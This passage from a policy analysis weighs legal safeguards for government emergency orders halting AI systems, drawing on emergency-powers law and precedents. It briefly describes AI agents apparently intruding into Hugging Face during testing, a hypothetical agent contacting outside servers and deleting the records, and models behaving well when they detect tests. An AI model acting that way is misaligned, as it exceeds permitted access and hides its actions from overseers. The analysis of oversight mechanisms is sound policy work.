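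Lawyers had a version of this argument, mostly about terrorism, long before anyone proposed an AI kill switch. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue for trusting the executive. They reason that a government already using its powers well can gain security only by giving up some liberty, and vice versa, and that in an emergency the best balance shifts towards security. The executive has secret information and can act quickly, while judges know less about the threat and are used to rules made for ordinary times. Posner and Vermeule allow that presidents may panic or abuse their powers, but they argue that judges are no better at spotting this during a crisis, so second-guessing the executive will block good measures as well as bad ones.

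Their point about speed applies to AI, but their point about information mostly does not. The government often knows more than anyone else during a terrorist attack, whereas in an AI emergency the developer usually has the logs, the model and the staff who understand them. On the day officials forced Fable offline, a judge who had read Amazon's report would probably have known almost as much as the officials did.

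Posner and Vermeule also argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that public opinion restrains a president more than the law does, because presidents need voters and other politicians to believe them. This restraint works poorly for an unpublished order that ends in a settlement after 18 days, because voters cannot punish an abuse they never learn about.

Oren Gross argues in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that stretching the law to fit each emergency permanently weakens it, because the next official inherits the stretched version. He would keep the rules strict and accept that an official may sometimes break them to prevent a disaster. The official would then have to admit it openly, and the public would decide what follows. A legislature might approve the action afterwards and protect the official from lawsuits, or a prosecutor might bring charges. Officials cannot know the outcome in advance,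 so they should break the law only when they are very sure.

One thing that went wrong in June 2026, as Gross describes well, is that the next commerce secretary can still use the department's stretched reading of export law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar complaint by Alan Rozenshtein, that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using it.

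Gross's approach has two problems as a plan for AI emergencies. First, officials usually can't stop an AI system by themselves. They need the help of a developer, cloud company or utility, whose lawyers will ask what law requires it to obey. Second, the public may have no way to judge whether a shutdown was justified, because people see no harm whether the system was dangerous and stopped in time or was harmless all along.

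A few people would go further than Gross. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, an essay published during Joe Biden's presidency, argues that the president could put government-appointed directors on AI companies' boards, and could ignore the Supreme Court in a true emergency if it ruled against him. Its precedent is Abraham Lincoln, who in 1861 disregarded Chief Justice Taney's ruling that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine a detention. But Lincoln defended himself publicly to Congress, which authorised suspensions in 1863. Whatever his reasons, a president who defied the courts to take over AI companies would be doing what opponents of step-in fear most.

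Stephen Holmes's *In Case of Emergency* (2009) argues that following rules is compatible with acting fast. Holmes points to hospital emergency rooms, where minutes matter but staff still follow well-practised protocols, because people in a hurry make mistakes. Checking a patient's blood type takes a moment, and skipping the check can kill the patient. He argues that such rules, and having to justify decisions to outsiders, can make a government safer as well as more restrained, partly because a small group working in secret may never find out that its information is wrong.

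Holmes's argument suits AI particularly well, because a misaligned model could corrupt the evidence and an official could easily shut down the wrong system. But it supports quick checks better than slow ones, such as a two-week wait for a hearing, because emergency-room protocols take only seconds or minutes. Doctors have also refined their protocols on millions of patients, whereas the first officials to use an AI emergency power will have learned only from exercises.

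### The record of abuse

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared years with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. They found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, if four in every hundred democracies would otherwise have declined in a given year, about seven would have declined under a state of emergency.

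The study does not prove that the emergency powers caused the decline. A war or economic collapse can lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage democracy directly. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step, but might have found another way without it. Statistical controls can account only for measured differences. A national state of emergency also reaches much further than an order against one company's model, since it may let a government ban protests or detain people. The study is a good reason to distrust broad, open-ended powers, but it offers little guidance for drafting a narrow one.

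The best-known American case of step-in is President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered his commerce secretary to take them over to prevent a strike. A judge refused to intervene the next day, but another ruled against the seizure on April 29, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling six to three on June 2. Truman gave the mills back, and the workers then went on strike for 53 days, which reduced weapons production.

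The labour dispute behind Truman's seizure of the steel mills was real, not a pretext, and he told Congress at once what he had done. He lost because Congress had never given him the power to seize the mills and had instead provided for a court order to delay the strike, which he chose not to seek. The New Republic argues that AI is different because the steel mills were making steel and did not threaten the state. That is unconvincing, because the court's decision depended on who had authorised the seizure, not on what the mills made. The case does show that a court can undo a government takeover within two months during a war, at least when the asset, like a steel mill, cannot be copied.

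*Korematsu v. United States* is the more worrying precedent, because the Supreme Court had a chance to stop an abuse and did not. In 1942 the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. The court upheld the policy in December 1944 by six votes to three. The general in charge, John DeWitt, had claimed that Japanese Americans were signalling to enemy ships. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had found no support for this, and a naval intelligence officer had advised judging people individually. Justice Department lawyers wanted to warn the court about these problems, but the government's brief did not do so plainly. In 1983 a federal judge overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction because the government had withheld information from the court.

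The War Department also rewrote a passage in DeWitt's original report that said the army could not have told loyal people from disloyal ones however long it had. The change made the removal look more like a response to urgency. Claims that there was no time for a proper check deserve the same scrutiny as claims about the danger. Later review would have done little good without access to the government's own files.

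State governments provide more recent examples, though they involve overreach more than deceit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Cato Institute, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers and the argument had become partisan.

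### When delay cost lives

The record of regulators acting too slowly is just as serious. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after automated software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It told pilots how to respond but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the plane three days later.

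Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown began on March 23, 2020. In 2025 the official inquiry into the pandemic cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The true number could be quite different, because the modelling relied on assumptions about how people would have behaved, but few people now doubt that the delay did serious harm.

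Legal safeguards had little to do with either delay. The aviation regulator could have grounded the plane by emergency order without asking a judge, and British ministers could make urgent public-health rules before Parliament voted on them. They waited because they weren't sure, feared the consequences of being wrong, or thought a smaller step would do. OpenAI's staff made similar judgements when they let their cybersecurity test continue after the June alert, and removing court review would not have sped up any of these decisions.

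A procedural rule may have played a part in the Upper Big Branch disaster, an explosion that killed 29 coal miners in West Virginia in April 2010. American law allows much tougher enforcement, including repeated closures, at a mine with a pattern of serious violations. At the time, the regulator counted only violations no longer under appeal toward such a pattern, and mining companies appealed so many that thousands of cases were waiting. The regulator dropped this requirement in 2013. However, a programming error had also kept the mine off the regulator's list for closer attention, and inspectors could already order miners out of immediate danger without a hearing.

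These cases suggest that hesitation has led to more deaths than judicial review has, but nobody has a representative sample of harmful delays or of abuses, so the cases can't show how often either occurs. People investigate delays that end in disaster, but rarely notice a delay that gave someone time to discover that there was no emergency. Abuse can also stay hidden, as it did for almost forty years in Korematsu's case.

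### What both camps could accept

The two sides differ less in their practical proposals than in their arguments. Cato accepts that a governor should be able to act in the first hours of a genuine crisis. On the other side, ControlAI backed a British amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems and data centres but allow operators to challenge the decision in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, wants it to be democratically accountable and used only as a last resort, TechRadar reports in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave developers to carry out orders themselves and give officials no direct access to their servers, as Anadolu Agency notes.

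Most of these people could probably accept a power to halt a named system immediately for a short time, with the developer keeping the model and a court hearing any challenge. Some would still reject it. Thierer thinks such a law is far more likely to cause harm than to stop an attack, partly because companies may do only what it requires and stop competing on safety. Miotti would support the halt but consider it hopelessly inadequate without a ban.

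People who fear abuse of power and people who fear loss of control disagree about how much evidence should justify an emergency. Cato says a developer's internal warning should not be enough unless someone independent has examined it. This would protect companies from panic, but the only early signs of the Hugging Face intrusion were internal alerts that outsiders could not see. People who fear loss of control will want officials to act on such alerts. Broadband Breakfast points out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) that the Kill Switch Act might not have covered that intrusion either, since it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others.

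Cato's proposal and the British amendment differ just as much on what should happen when nobody decides. Cato wants a declaration to lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short time, such as 14 days. Under the British amendment, a data centre would stay shut until it had put protections and monitoring in place. Cato's rule would end officials' abuse of the power without anyone having to prove it, but it could also allow a dangerous model to be switched back on because a legislature was slow.

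## How much time court review, votes and proof requirements take

Several laws outside AI already set deadlines for court review or a vote. A US court has 24 hours to rule on the seizure of a failing financial firm. American officials can wiretap a suspected spy for up to seven days before a judge approves it. British emergency regulations lapse a week after ministers put them to Parliament unless both houses approve them. The abuse these checks prevent is harder to measure, because officials have never used some of the powers and use others in secret.

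### A judge with 24 hours

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 after the financial crisis. Title II of the act lets the Treasury secretary hand a failing financial company to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that deals with failed banks. It is a form of step-in with a judge built in. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two-thirds of the FDIC's board vote to recommend the seizure. Other agencies take part if the company is a broker or an insurer.
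2. The Treasury secretary finds that the company is in default or in danger of it, and that the other legal conditions are met.
3. If the company's board does not consent, the secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington.
4. A judge holds a confidential hearing, at which the company can object, and decides whether the secretary's finding is "arbitrary and capricious".
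5. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically and the FDIC takes over.

The petition is presumably secret because news of a seizure could cause the collapse that the seizure is meant to manage. Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition faces up to five years in prison.

A judge can work this fast because the question is narrow. Under the "arbitrary and capricious" test, the secretary needs to show a rational basis for the finding, which is much easier than proving the finding right. The judge reviews only whether the company is failing and whether it counts as a financial company. The secretary must also find that the failure would seriously damage financial stability and that no private rescue is available, but the judge does not review those findings. A secretary with a grudge against a failing company could therefore exaggerate the danger to financial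 stability and still win in court.

A judge who refuses the petition must explain why immediately, and the secretary can amend it and file again. A company that loses has 30 days to appeal, and the appeal judges consider the same narrow question. No court can pause the seizure in the meantime, so the FDIC may have sold much of the company by the time the judges rule.

The 24 hours also do not include the work done before the petition. The agencies' written recommendation has eight required parts, including an assessment of why ordinary bankruptcy would not be suitable and how the failure would affect low-income communities. In an AI emergency lasting hours, writing such a document could take officials longer than the judge would need to read it.

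No Treasury secretary is known to have used the power, so there is no record of what a judge would catch. GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies*, a 2025 report by Congress's audit agency, explains why officials did not use it when three large regional banks failed in the spring of 2023. Two of the banks had no parent company, and the law does not cover insured banks themselves. The third, Silicon Valley Bank, had a parent that went through ordinary bankruptcy. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e)* (2025) lists several recent failures in which officials made little or no use of Dodd-Frank's tools. Neither report suggests that the wait for a judge deterred officials.

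American law often lets regulators act against a bank before a court reviews the decision. Under *12 USC 191*, the official who supervises national banks can put one into receivership without notice or a hearing, and the bank then has 30 days to sue.

Nobody knows whether a judge could hold a meaningful hearing in 24 hours. Congress told the Washington court to write rules that would make the deadline workable. Credit Slips' *Dodd-Frank Resolution Authority* (2011), a post on a bankruptcy law blog, called the rules skeletal and said half of their text repeated the statute. A group of states challenged the procedure as unconstitutional, but in 2015 the D.C. Circuit threw out their claim without ruling on the procedure's constitutionality, because the power had not harmed them.

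### Acting first and asking a judge within seven days

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a special court that approves wiretaps of suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government normally has to submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling (Department of Justice, 2026), so routine prior review takes about a week.

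The emergency procedure avoids that wait. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* provision, the Attorney General can authorise a wiretap immediately if they reasonably conclude that there is no time to get an order and that the evidence would support one. The Attorney General must tell a judge when authorising the wiretap and apply for approval within seven days. The wiretap ends if no judge has approved it by then, whereas under Dodd-Frank the government's action can go ahead if the court does not rule in time.

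If officials never get approval, they also cannot use the information in any court or agency proceeding. They can use what they learned about Americans for other purposes only if it points to a threat of death or serious injury. Under the U.S. Code, the judge must ensure that the Americans named in the application are notified, although the government can ask to postpone this.

An AI statute could copy the idea. If a judge refused to continue an emergency order, the government would have to return any logs it had obtained from the developer while the order was in force, give up any model access it had gained, and release the developer from any promises. Officials would then gain less from using an emergency as a pretext, although they would still know what they had seen.

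U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-511* (1978) originally gave the Attorney General 24 hours to apply. Congress extended this deadline to 72 hours after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and to seven days in 2008. Attorney General John Ashcroft told Congress in 2003 that he had approved more than 170 emergency authorisations the previous year, over three times as many as in the preceding 23 years combined. The rise shows how quickly an exception can become routine, although the attacks explain much of it.

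The approval rate depends on whether drafts are counted. The Department of Justice counts only final applications for electronic surveillance, and reports that the court approved all 250 in 2025, eight of them with modifications. The court system also counts applications for physical searches, and it includes drafts that the government changed or withdrew after a judge raised concerns. Of the 257 drafts in its count, the court granted 157 as submitted. The other 39% include 82 that it modified, 15 that it denied in part and three that it denied in full.

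Neither figure measures how much abuse the court stopped, since a modification might correct a date or remove half the targets. In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate that about 24% of applications over three months had changed substantively because of the court's questions, which suggests that many of the changes matter. A high approval rate may also mean that officials prepare their applications carefully because they expect those questions. Neither figure separates emergency wiretaps from routine ones. The government reports the emergency figures to congressional committees but does not publish them.

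The court can miss serious errors in an application, as the case of Carter Page shows. Between October 2016 and June 2017, it approved four applications to monitor Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. An FBI lawyer later admitted altering an email while the last application was being prepared, and the department conceded that at least the last two did not meet the legal standard.

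These were ordinary applications, and each had been through prior review. More time would not have helped much, because the judges heard only from the government and no one present had a reason to look for mistakes. A judge who heard only from officials about Fable 5 would have had the same problem, because the main evidence against the order came from Anthropic.

### How fast a legislature can vote

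A legislature can act almost as quickly as a court if its leaders want it to. In April 2025 the Chinese owner of British Steel had stopped buying enough raw materials to keep the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running, and a furnace that cools can be ruined. The government recalled Parliament from its Easter break on a Friday, and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act passed both houses and became law the next day. It lets a minister direct how a steel company uses its plant and, if the company disobeys, enter by force and take control.

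Conditions for a quick vote were unusually favourable. Ministers had been negotiating with the owner for weeks, the government had a large majority, and anyone could understand why a furnace must not go cold. Legislators would find it harder to judge in one day whether an AI agent's odd network traffic was dangerous. The speed also weakened the safeguards. The act passed without the expiry date that opposition politicians wanted, and ministers promised regular updates instead. Parliament voted to create the power and left the minister to decide when to use it.

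Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can make emergency regulations at once, but must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them, and they expire after 30 days in any case. Parliament can also amend them. If it is on a long break, it has to be recalled.

Ministers did not use this act even during the COVID-19 pandemic. They relied mainly on a public health law that gave Parliament 28 days, not counting long breaks, to approve urgent rules. The first English lockdown rules took effect on March 26, 2020, and the House of Commons approved them 39 days later, on May 4. Ministers who can choose between two emergency laws may well choose the one with the slower check, so a drafter who adds a strict new power needs to close off the looser old ones.

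### Why a vote to continue protects more than a vote to stop

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president's declaration takes effect without a vote, and Congress can then vote to end it. At first, a simple majority in each house was enough. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in an immigration case that Congress cannot overrule the executive this way without giving the president a chance to veto the decision. Congress amended the act in 1985, and ending an emergency that the president wants to keep now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

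In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall. The House voted to end it by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. If the law had required Congress to approve the emergency, the declaration would have lapsed, because only 41 senators supported it.

If legislators must vote to stop an emergency, the president can keep it going with the support of just over a third of one house, but if they must vote to continue it, the president needs a majority in both. When legislators avoid taking a position and don't vote, the emergency continues under the first system and ends under the second. American emergencies formally expire after a year, but the president alone can renew them. The one that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years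 later.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to renew over time. The president could act alone for about a week. A simple majority of Congress could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two-month renewal would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and all later ones 80%. If all 435 members of the House voted, the number needed would rise from 218 to 261, 305 and finally 348. South Africa's constitution has a milder form. A state of emergency there lasts up to 21 days, a majority can extend it once, and later extensions need 60%.

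The rising requirement counters legislators' tendency to get used to approving ordinary renewal votes. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times, until November 2017. But even an 80% rule would not have blocked the first extension, which the National Assembly passed by 551 votes to 6.

The main argument against Ackerman's plan is that after about six months, just over a fifth of the legislature could end emergency powers even if the emergency is genuine. He expects countries to handle lasting problems through ordinary laws. That is reasonable for terrorism, but a dangerous model is still dangerous after an order expires, and its developer would need the support of only 88 House members to get the model back.

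Votes also suit long orders better than short ones. The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under South Africa's 21-day rule it would have ended before anyone had to vote. A seven-day rule would have forced Congress to vote by June 19, while the model was offline and the government still had to justify the order. But Congress would have had to judge a technical dispute about one company, which a court is better placed to do. A vote is more useful for deciding whether the government should keep an emergency power at all, or whether a halt lasting months should continue.

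### What each standard of proof would allow

A proof requirement adds no fixed delay, but officials need time to gather the proof. Three standards are plausible for an AI emergency.

"Credible evidence" has no settled legal definition, but it usually means evidence that somebody could reasonably believe, without weighing it against opposing evidence. New York once required only "some credible evidence" to list a person on its register of suspected child abusers. In *Valmonte v. Bane* (1994), a federal appeals court noted that nearly three-quarters of the people who contested their listing eventually succeeded, and blamed the low standard for much of the error. People with strong cases are more likely to contest a listing, so the error rate across the whole register was probably lower.

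The "substantial evidence" standard is lower than its name suggests. The US Supreme Court has defined it as enough relevant evidence for a reasonable mind to accept a conclusion. A court applying it reviews the whole record, including the evidence against the government, but does not decide whether the official reached the best answer.

"Clear and convincing evidence" means that the claim is highly probable. American courts require it, for example, before a state commits someone to a psychiatric hospital. In a survey of federal judges that the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff published in 1982, judges on average put this standard at a probability of about 75%, and probable cause, the FISA standard, at about 45%.

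In a hypothetical case, a developer runs an AI agent 40 times in a sealed test. The agent contacts an outside server without permission in six runs, and in two of those it deletes the record of the connection. A government laboratory then tests the same model 40 times and sees no outside connections. The developer blames a faulty network setting and says the deletions were routine clean-up. One outside expert agrees, but another thinks the agent was hiding what it did.

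Suppose the statute allows three orders, each with its own required finding:

| Order and required finding | Credible evidence | Substantial evidence | Clear and convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the model's internet access, if it made connections without permission | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Suspend the model, if it hid the connections deliberately | Allowed | Probably allowed | Refused |
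| Take over the servers, if serious harm outside the company is imminent | Arguably allowed | Probably refused | Refused |

The network logs prove that the connections happened, so an official could issue the mildest order even under the strictest standard. The deletions and one expert's opinion could persuade a reasonable person that the agent was hiding something, but they don't make it highly probable. Almost nothing in the file concerns imminent harm, but under the credible evidence standard an official could still argue that an agent that hides its activity is probably planning something worse.

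The two laboratories almost certainly set up the test differently. If the agent made outside connections in 15% of runs wherever it was tested, the chance that the government would see none in 40 runs is under 0.2%. Repeating the same tests would therefore not resolve the dispute. Somebody has to find the difference and run the test again with the network setting corrected. If each run takes three hours and ten can run at once, 40 new runs take 12 hours, but finding the difference could take much longer.

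What officials must prove can matter more than the standard of proof. If a statute required clear and convincing evidence of a coming catastrophe, it would block nearly every early order, including many that are justified when the potential harm is very large. If it instead required the same standard of proof for a specific act, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server, officials could act as soon as they had the logs. This requirement would also be harder to abuse, because officials could not meet it by describing a worse disaster. However, drafters would have to guess in advance which acts are dangerous.

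### Secret evidence and scarce experts

Secret evidence slows a review because fewer people can take part. Their office entitles US federal judges to see classified evidence in their cases without a security clearance, but their clerks and the company's lawyers and experts need one, which can take months to get. A judge in a hurry may therefore hear only the government's side, as in the Page case.

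The FISA court avoids some of this delay by choosing people beforehand. The U.S. Code's *Designation of judges* provision has the Chief Justice designate 11 judges, at least three of whom must live within 20 miles of Washington. Since 2015 the court has also had to keep a list of at least five outsiders who are eligible for security clearance and can argue in cases that raise a new legal question. An AI court could keep a similar list of lawyers and engineers to challenge the government's evidence at a few hours' notice. Appointing people in advance is risky, however, if the officials who issue emergency orders can also choose the judges, because they could pick ones who would never refuse.

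Technical staff may be harder to find than judges. In the invented case, someone independent has to compare two test environments, which requires the model, suitable computers and an agreement with the developer. Arranging these during an emergency could take days. If independent staff had standing access, a permanent right to examine and test the model, they would already have the equipment and know how the developer runs its tests. The remaining delay might be little more than the 12 hours of new test runs.

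Large financial companies already have to file regular plans showing how they could go through bankruptcy in an orderly way, and regulators tell them what weaknesses they find. GAO counted 79 companies that must do this. Most of the weaknesses were in plans from 2013 to 2015, and officials say the plans have matured since. AI developers could file similar plans for shutting down their models, although the early ones would probably be poor.

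Government readiness also fades when a power goes unused. In 2023 the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had not consistently focused on preparing for a Dodd-Frank seizure, and made 17 recommendations. By March 2025 the agency had fully addressed seven, and it warned GAO that planned staff cuts could affect the timing of the rest. An office that waits years for its first AI emergency could easily become unprepared too, so its staff would need regular exercises.

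### When nobody decides in time

If a judge does not rule in time, the law's default outcome determines which side gains from the delay. Under Dodd-Frank the order goes ahead, so the government could benefit from filing thousands of pages late at night. FISA instead ends the wiretap, which gives the government a strong reason to file quickly and clearly. FISA's rule is safer where officials control the evidence.

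In an AI emergency, the developer usually controls the evidence. If a shutdown order always lapsed after seven days, the developer could withhold its logs until then and switch the model back on. One solution is to let the order lapse by default but pause the seven-day limit while the developer is withholding something the judge has asked for. The judge, not the government, would have to decide whether the developer was withholding anything.

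The default when a judge has not ruled in time should also depend on whether the action can be undone. Dodd-Frank allows an irreversible seizure by default because a financial panic can spread in hours. A temporary halt to an AI model is easier to reverse, so leaving it in place for another day while a judge finishes reading does limited harm. A takeover (step-in) is harder to undo, so if the judge has not ruled on it, the safer default is to refuse it and keep the halt in place.

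In the table below, the delays for courts and votes come from the laws and proposals, while those for standards of proof are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | Delay | Abuse it stops | Abuse it misses | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court approval before a seizure (Dodd-Frank) | Up to 24 hours, after two agency votes | Seizing a company that is plainly not failing | Exaggerating the wider danger | The seizure goes ahead |
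| Court approval after a wiretap starts (FISA) | None at first; approval needed within seven days | Continuing without adequate evidence | False or missing evidence that nobody challenges | The wiretap ends |
| Emergency statute (Steel Industry Act) | One day of debate, after a recall | Taking a new power that Parliament opposes | Later misuse of a broad power | The power stays |
| Vote to approve (Civil Contingencies Act) | None at first; approval needed within seven days | Continuing without a majority | Very short orders, or abuse that a loyal majority supports | The regulations lapse |
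| Rising votes to renew (Ackerman) | None for about a week; a new vote every two months | Long emergencies with narrow support | Brief or very popular abuse | The emergency lapses |
| Vote to stop (National Emergencies Act) | None | Abuse that two-thirds of both houses oppose | Most abuse that the president's party tolerates | The emergency continues |
| Credible evidence | Hours, if the logs are at hand | Claims with nothing behind them | Selective or ambiguous evidence | No order without the proof |
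| Substantial evidence | About a day | Conclusions no reasonable person would reach | Weak cases with some expert support | No order without the proof |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Days or weeks | Most orders based on ambiguous evidence | Convincing fabrications | No order without the proof |

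## How to build a fast provisional order

A provisional order for AI would halt a system at once and leave most of the checking for the days that follow. Its drafters can draw on similar orders that American and British officials already use against pilots, mines and company takeovers.

### Orders that already take effect before a full hearing

| Order | Who issues it | First chance to challenge it | When it ends |
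|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order (US) | A judge, who may hear only one side | The other side can ask to end it on two days' notice | After 14 days, with one extension of up to 14 more |
| Emergency suspension of a pilot's or airline's certificate (US) | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Petition within 48 hours; ruling on the emergency within five days | No fixed date, but the full appeal must finish within 60 days |
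| Mine withdrawal order (US) | A mine inspector | Expedited hearing, normally on at least four days' notice | When an inspector finds that the danger is over |
| Surface mine closure (US) | An inspector | Decision within five days of a request for temporary relief | After 30 days, unless officials have held a public hearing at or near the mine |
| Interim order under the National Security and Investment Act (UK) | A minister | A court claim by the company | When the minister finishes assessing the deal |

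Restraining orders show how a court can act after hearing only one side. A lawyer who wants one without notifying the opponent must supply sworn facts showing immediate and irreparable harm. The lawyer must also describe any attempt to give notice and explain why the judge should not require it. The court must then hold a fuller hearing as soon as possible.

The head of the FAA can issue emergency aviation orders "with or without notice" but must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency (FindLaw, *49 U.S.C. § 46105*). The 48-hour petition applies to orders against certificates. The judge who rules on it decides whether letting the pilot or airline keep operating during the appeal would probably endanger aviation safety (FindLaw, procedural rule). An older version of the rule required the judge to assume that the FAA's allegations were true (GPO, 2010), but the current one lets the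 judge look beyond them.

Britain's interim orders stop companies from completing a deal, or handing over sensitive technology, before the minister decides whether the deal is safe. The minister normally has 30 working days to assess it and can add another 45.

The US Supreme Court approved the basic approach in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). Coal companies argued that the constitution entitled them to a hearing before an inspector closed a surface mine. A lower court had ruled that the promised five-day response came too late. The Supreme Court disagreed because the closures protected public safety, a prompt hearing followed, and the law defined fairly precisely when inspectors should act. One test was whether a rational person would refuse to expose themselves to the danger. Reviewers had overturned some closure orders, but the court took this as a sign that the review worked.

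*Hodel* supports acting against AI systems before a hearing, but the comparison is imperfect. A mine inspector can see an unstable wall of rock, but an official reading an AI agent's logs may not know what a rational person would conclude from them. An AI statute would therefore need to list specific dangerous acts to give officials guidance as clear as the mining law's.

### Writing the order

The order should begin with a finding that names the system, describes the danger and lists the evidence, and a senior official should sign it personally. The U.S. Code already requires aviation orders to include the facts behind them, and the FAA must serve the orders on the people they affect. With a prepared form, writing the finding might take an hour. The finding would stop officials from inventing a new explanation later, or from using evidence about one model to shut down a whole company.

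In a fast-moving emergency, officials may not know exactly which system is responsible. Hugging Face could describe what its attackers were doing days before anyone knew they were OpenAI's agents. A statute could let officials identify a system by its behaviour and the accounts or servers it is using, and correct the name later.

Officials should then choose the mildest measure that will work. British ministers must similarly have reasonable grounds to consider the terms of an interim order necessary and proportionate. Requiring the mildest measure prevents officials from using a small fault as an excuse for a large shutdown, but comparing the options takes time. Trying a mild measure first is also risky, because an agent that loses one connection may find another while officials wait to see whether the measure worked. Officials should be able to order a full halt at once if they state why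 a milder measure would probably fail, and they should have to reconsider that choice within a day.

The order should take effect immediately, since that is how it saves time over prior review. Immediate effect does nothing to prevent abuse, and a dishonest official may want only a short halt if a company is about to launch a product. Officials can reduce the risk by telephoning the developer and a judge on duty before they sign, as long as they don't have to wait for an answer.

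### Keeping the evidence and leaving the model with its owner

None of the forty AI laws and policies that Perez surveyed fully explains what people must preserve after stopping a system. A provisional order should require the developer to keep the model's logs and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to switch off automatic deletion. Otherwise, a developer could destroy evidence that the system was dangerous, or an official could destroy evidence that it wasn't.

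The developer can compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and send the codes to the court. Either side can then prove that it left the files alone without handing them over. Taking a full copy of a running agent's memory could delay the halt, so when an agent is doing harm the developer should stop it first and save what remains. Deleting the model's weights would impose a permanent penalty before any hearing, and nobody could test the model afterwards. If the weights are kept, they could be stolen, so the safer choice is to store them on offline machines that no employee can open alone.

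The government should not receive the model's weights or any ownership stake in the developer at this stage. Its experts would have to test the model on the developer's computers, which might take hours longer than testing their own copy, but a dishonest official would have much less to gain from declaring a false emergency.

This rule works badly when the danger comes from the developer, for example if its executives are using the model to plan a coup. A court could then give the model's weights to a neutral custodian. If only step-in would help, officials could ask a judge to approve it during the halt.

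### The first hearing and the rising standard of proof

Aviation's five-day deadline is a sensible limit for the first hearing. A full hearing on an emergency aviation appeal, with evidence and cross-examination, typically takes one or two days, according to NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, guidance from the board that hears those appeals. An AI hearing could be that short if the judge asked only whether the dangerous act happened, whether this system did it, and whether the order goes further than necessary.

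The government should have to prove its case. The old aviation rule assumed that the regulator's facts were true, so it would have been useless to Anthropic, whose main argument was that officials had misunderstood the bypass. The hearing should also take place even if the developer does not ask for one. Pilots have to petition within 48 hours, but an AI developer may prefer to settle, as Anthropic did over Fable. The government should have to file its evidence within 48 hours even if it has reached a deal.

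None of this delays the halt, but it does take engineers away from containing the danger, and a judge with incomplete evidence may lift an order that was right. The judge could narrow a doubtful order before ending it, or give the government a day to appeal before the system goes back online.

The standard of proof should rise as officials have more time to investigate. One possible schedule starts at hour 0 by requiring credible evidence of a specific dangerous act, then requires substantial evidence by day 5 and clear and convincing evidence by day 14. This lets officials act on an early warning but stops them from relying on it for a month.

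The evidence for some real dangers may never meet the highest standard, especially if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test. The statute could let milder restrictions continue on weaker evidence. For example, if the government has only substantial evidence on day 14, the model might return to service without internet access.

### Ending the order and preventing a copy of it

Under the same schedule, the order would expire on day 14 unless a judge extended it, and on day 30 in any case. After that, the government would need an ordinary law or a court judgment. Expiry doesn't slow the emergency response, and it prevents a temporary order from becoming permanent simply because nobody lifted it.

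If the model might still be dangerous on day 30, officials would have to start preparing that longer-term case in the first week, while still handling the emergency. A judge should be able to pause the deadline if the developer withholds evidence, as Britain's law pauses the minister's deadline until a company provides the information it is required to give.

The order should also state what the developer must do to get the system back sooner. Perez notes that current laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this, although Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned in stages as Anthropic produced evidence.

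The law should bar a second order on the same facts, so that the government can't issue a series of short orders without ever having to defend one. The rule must also cover orders issued under other laws or by other agencies. Otherwise, the Commerce Department could replace an expired AI order with an export-control letter. The rule's weakness is that old facts can take on a new meaning. For example, OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' messages by early July 2026 but did not yet understand them. A judge could allow a second order if the government has a new analysis of old evidence, but an official should not be able to decide that alone. Asking the judge might delay the order by a few hours.

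### Publishing reasons and paying for mistakes

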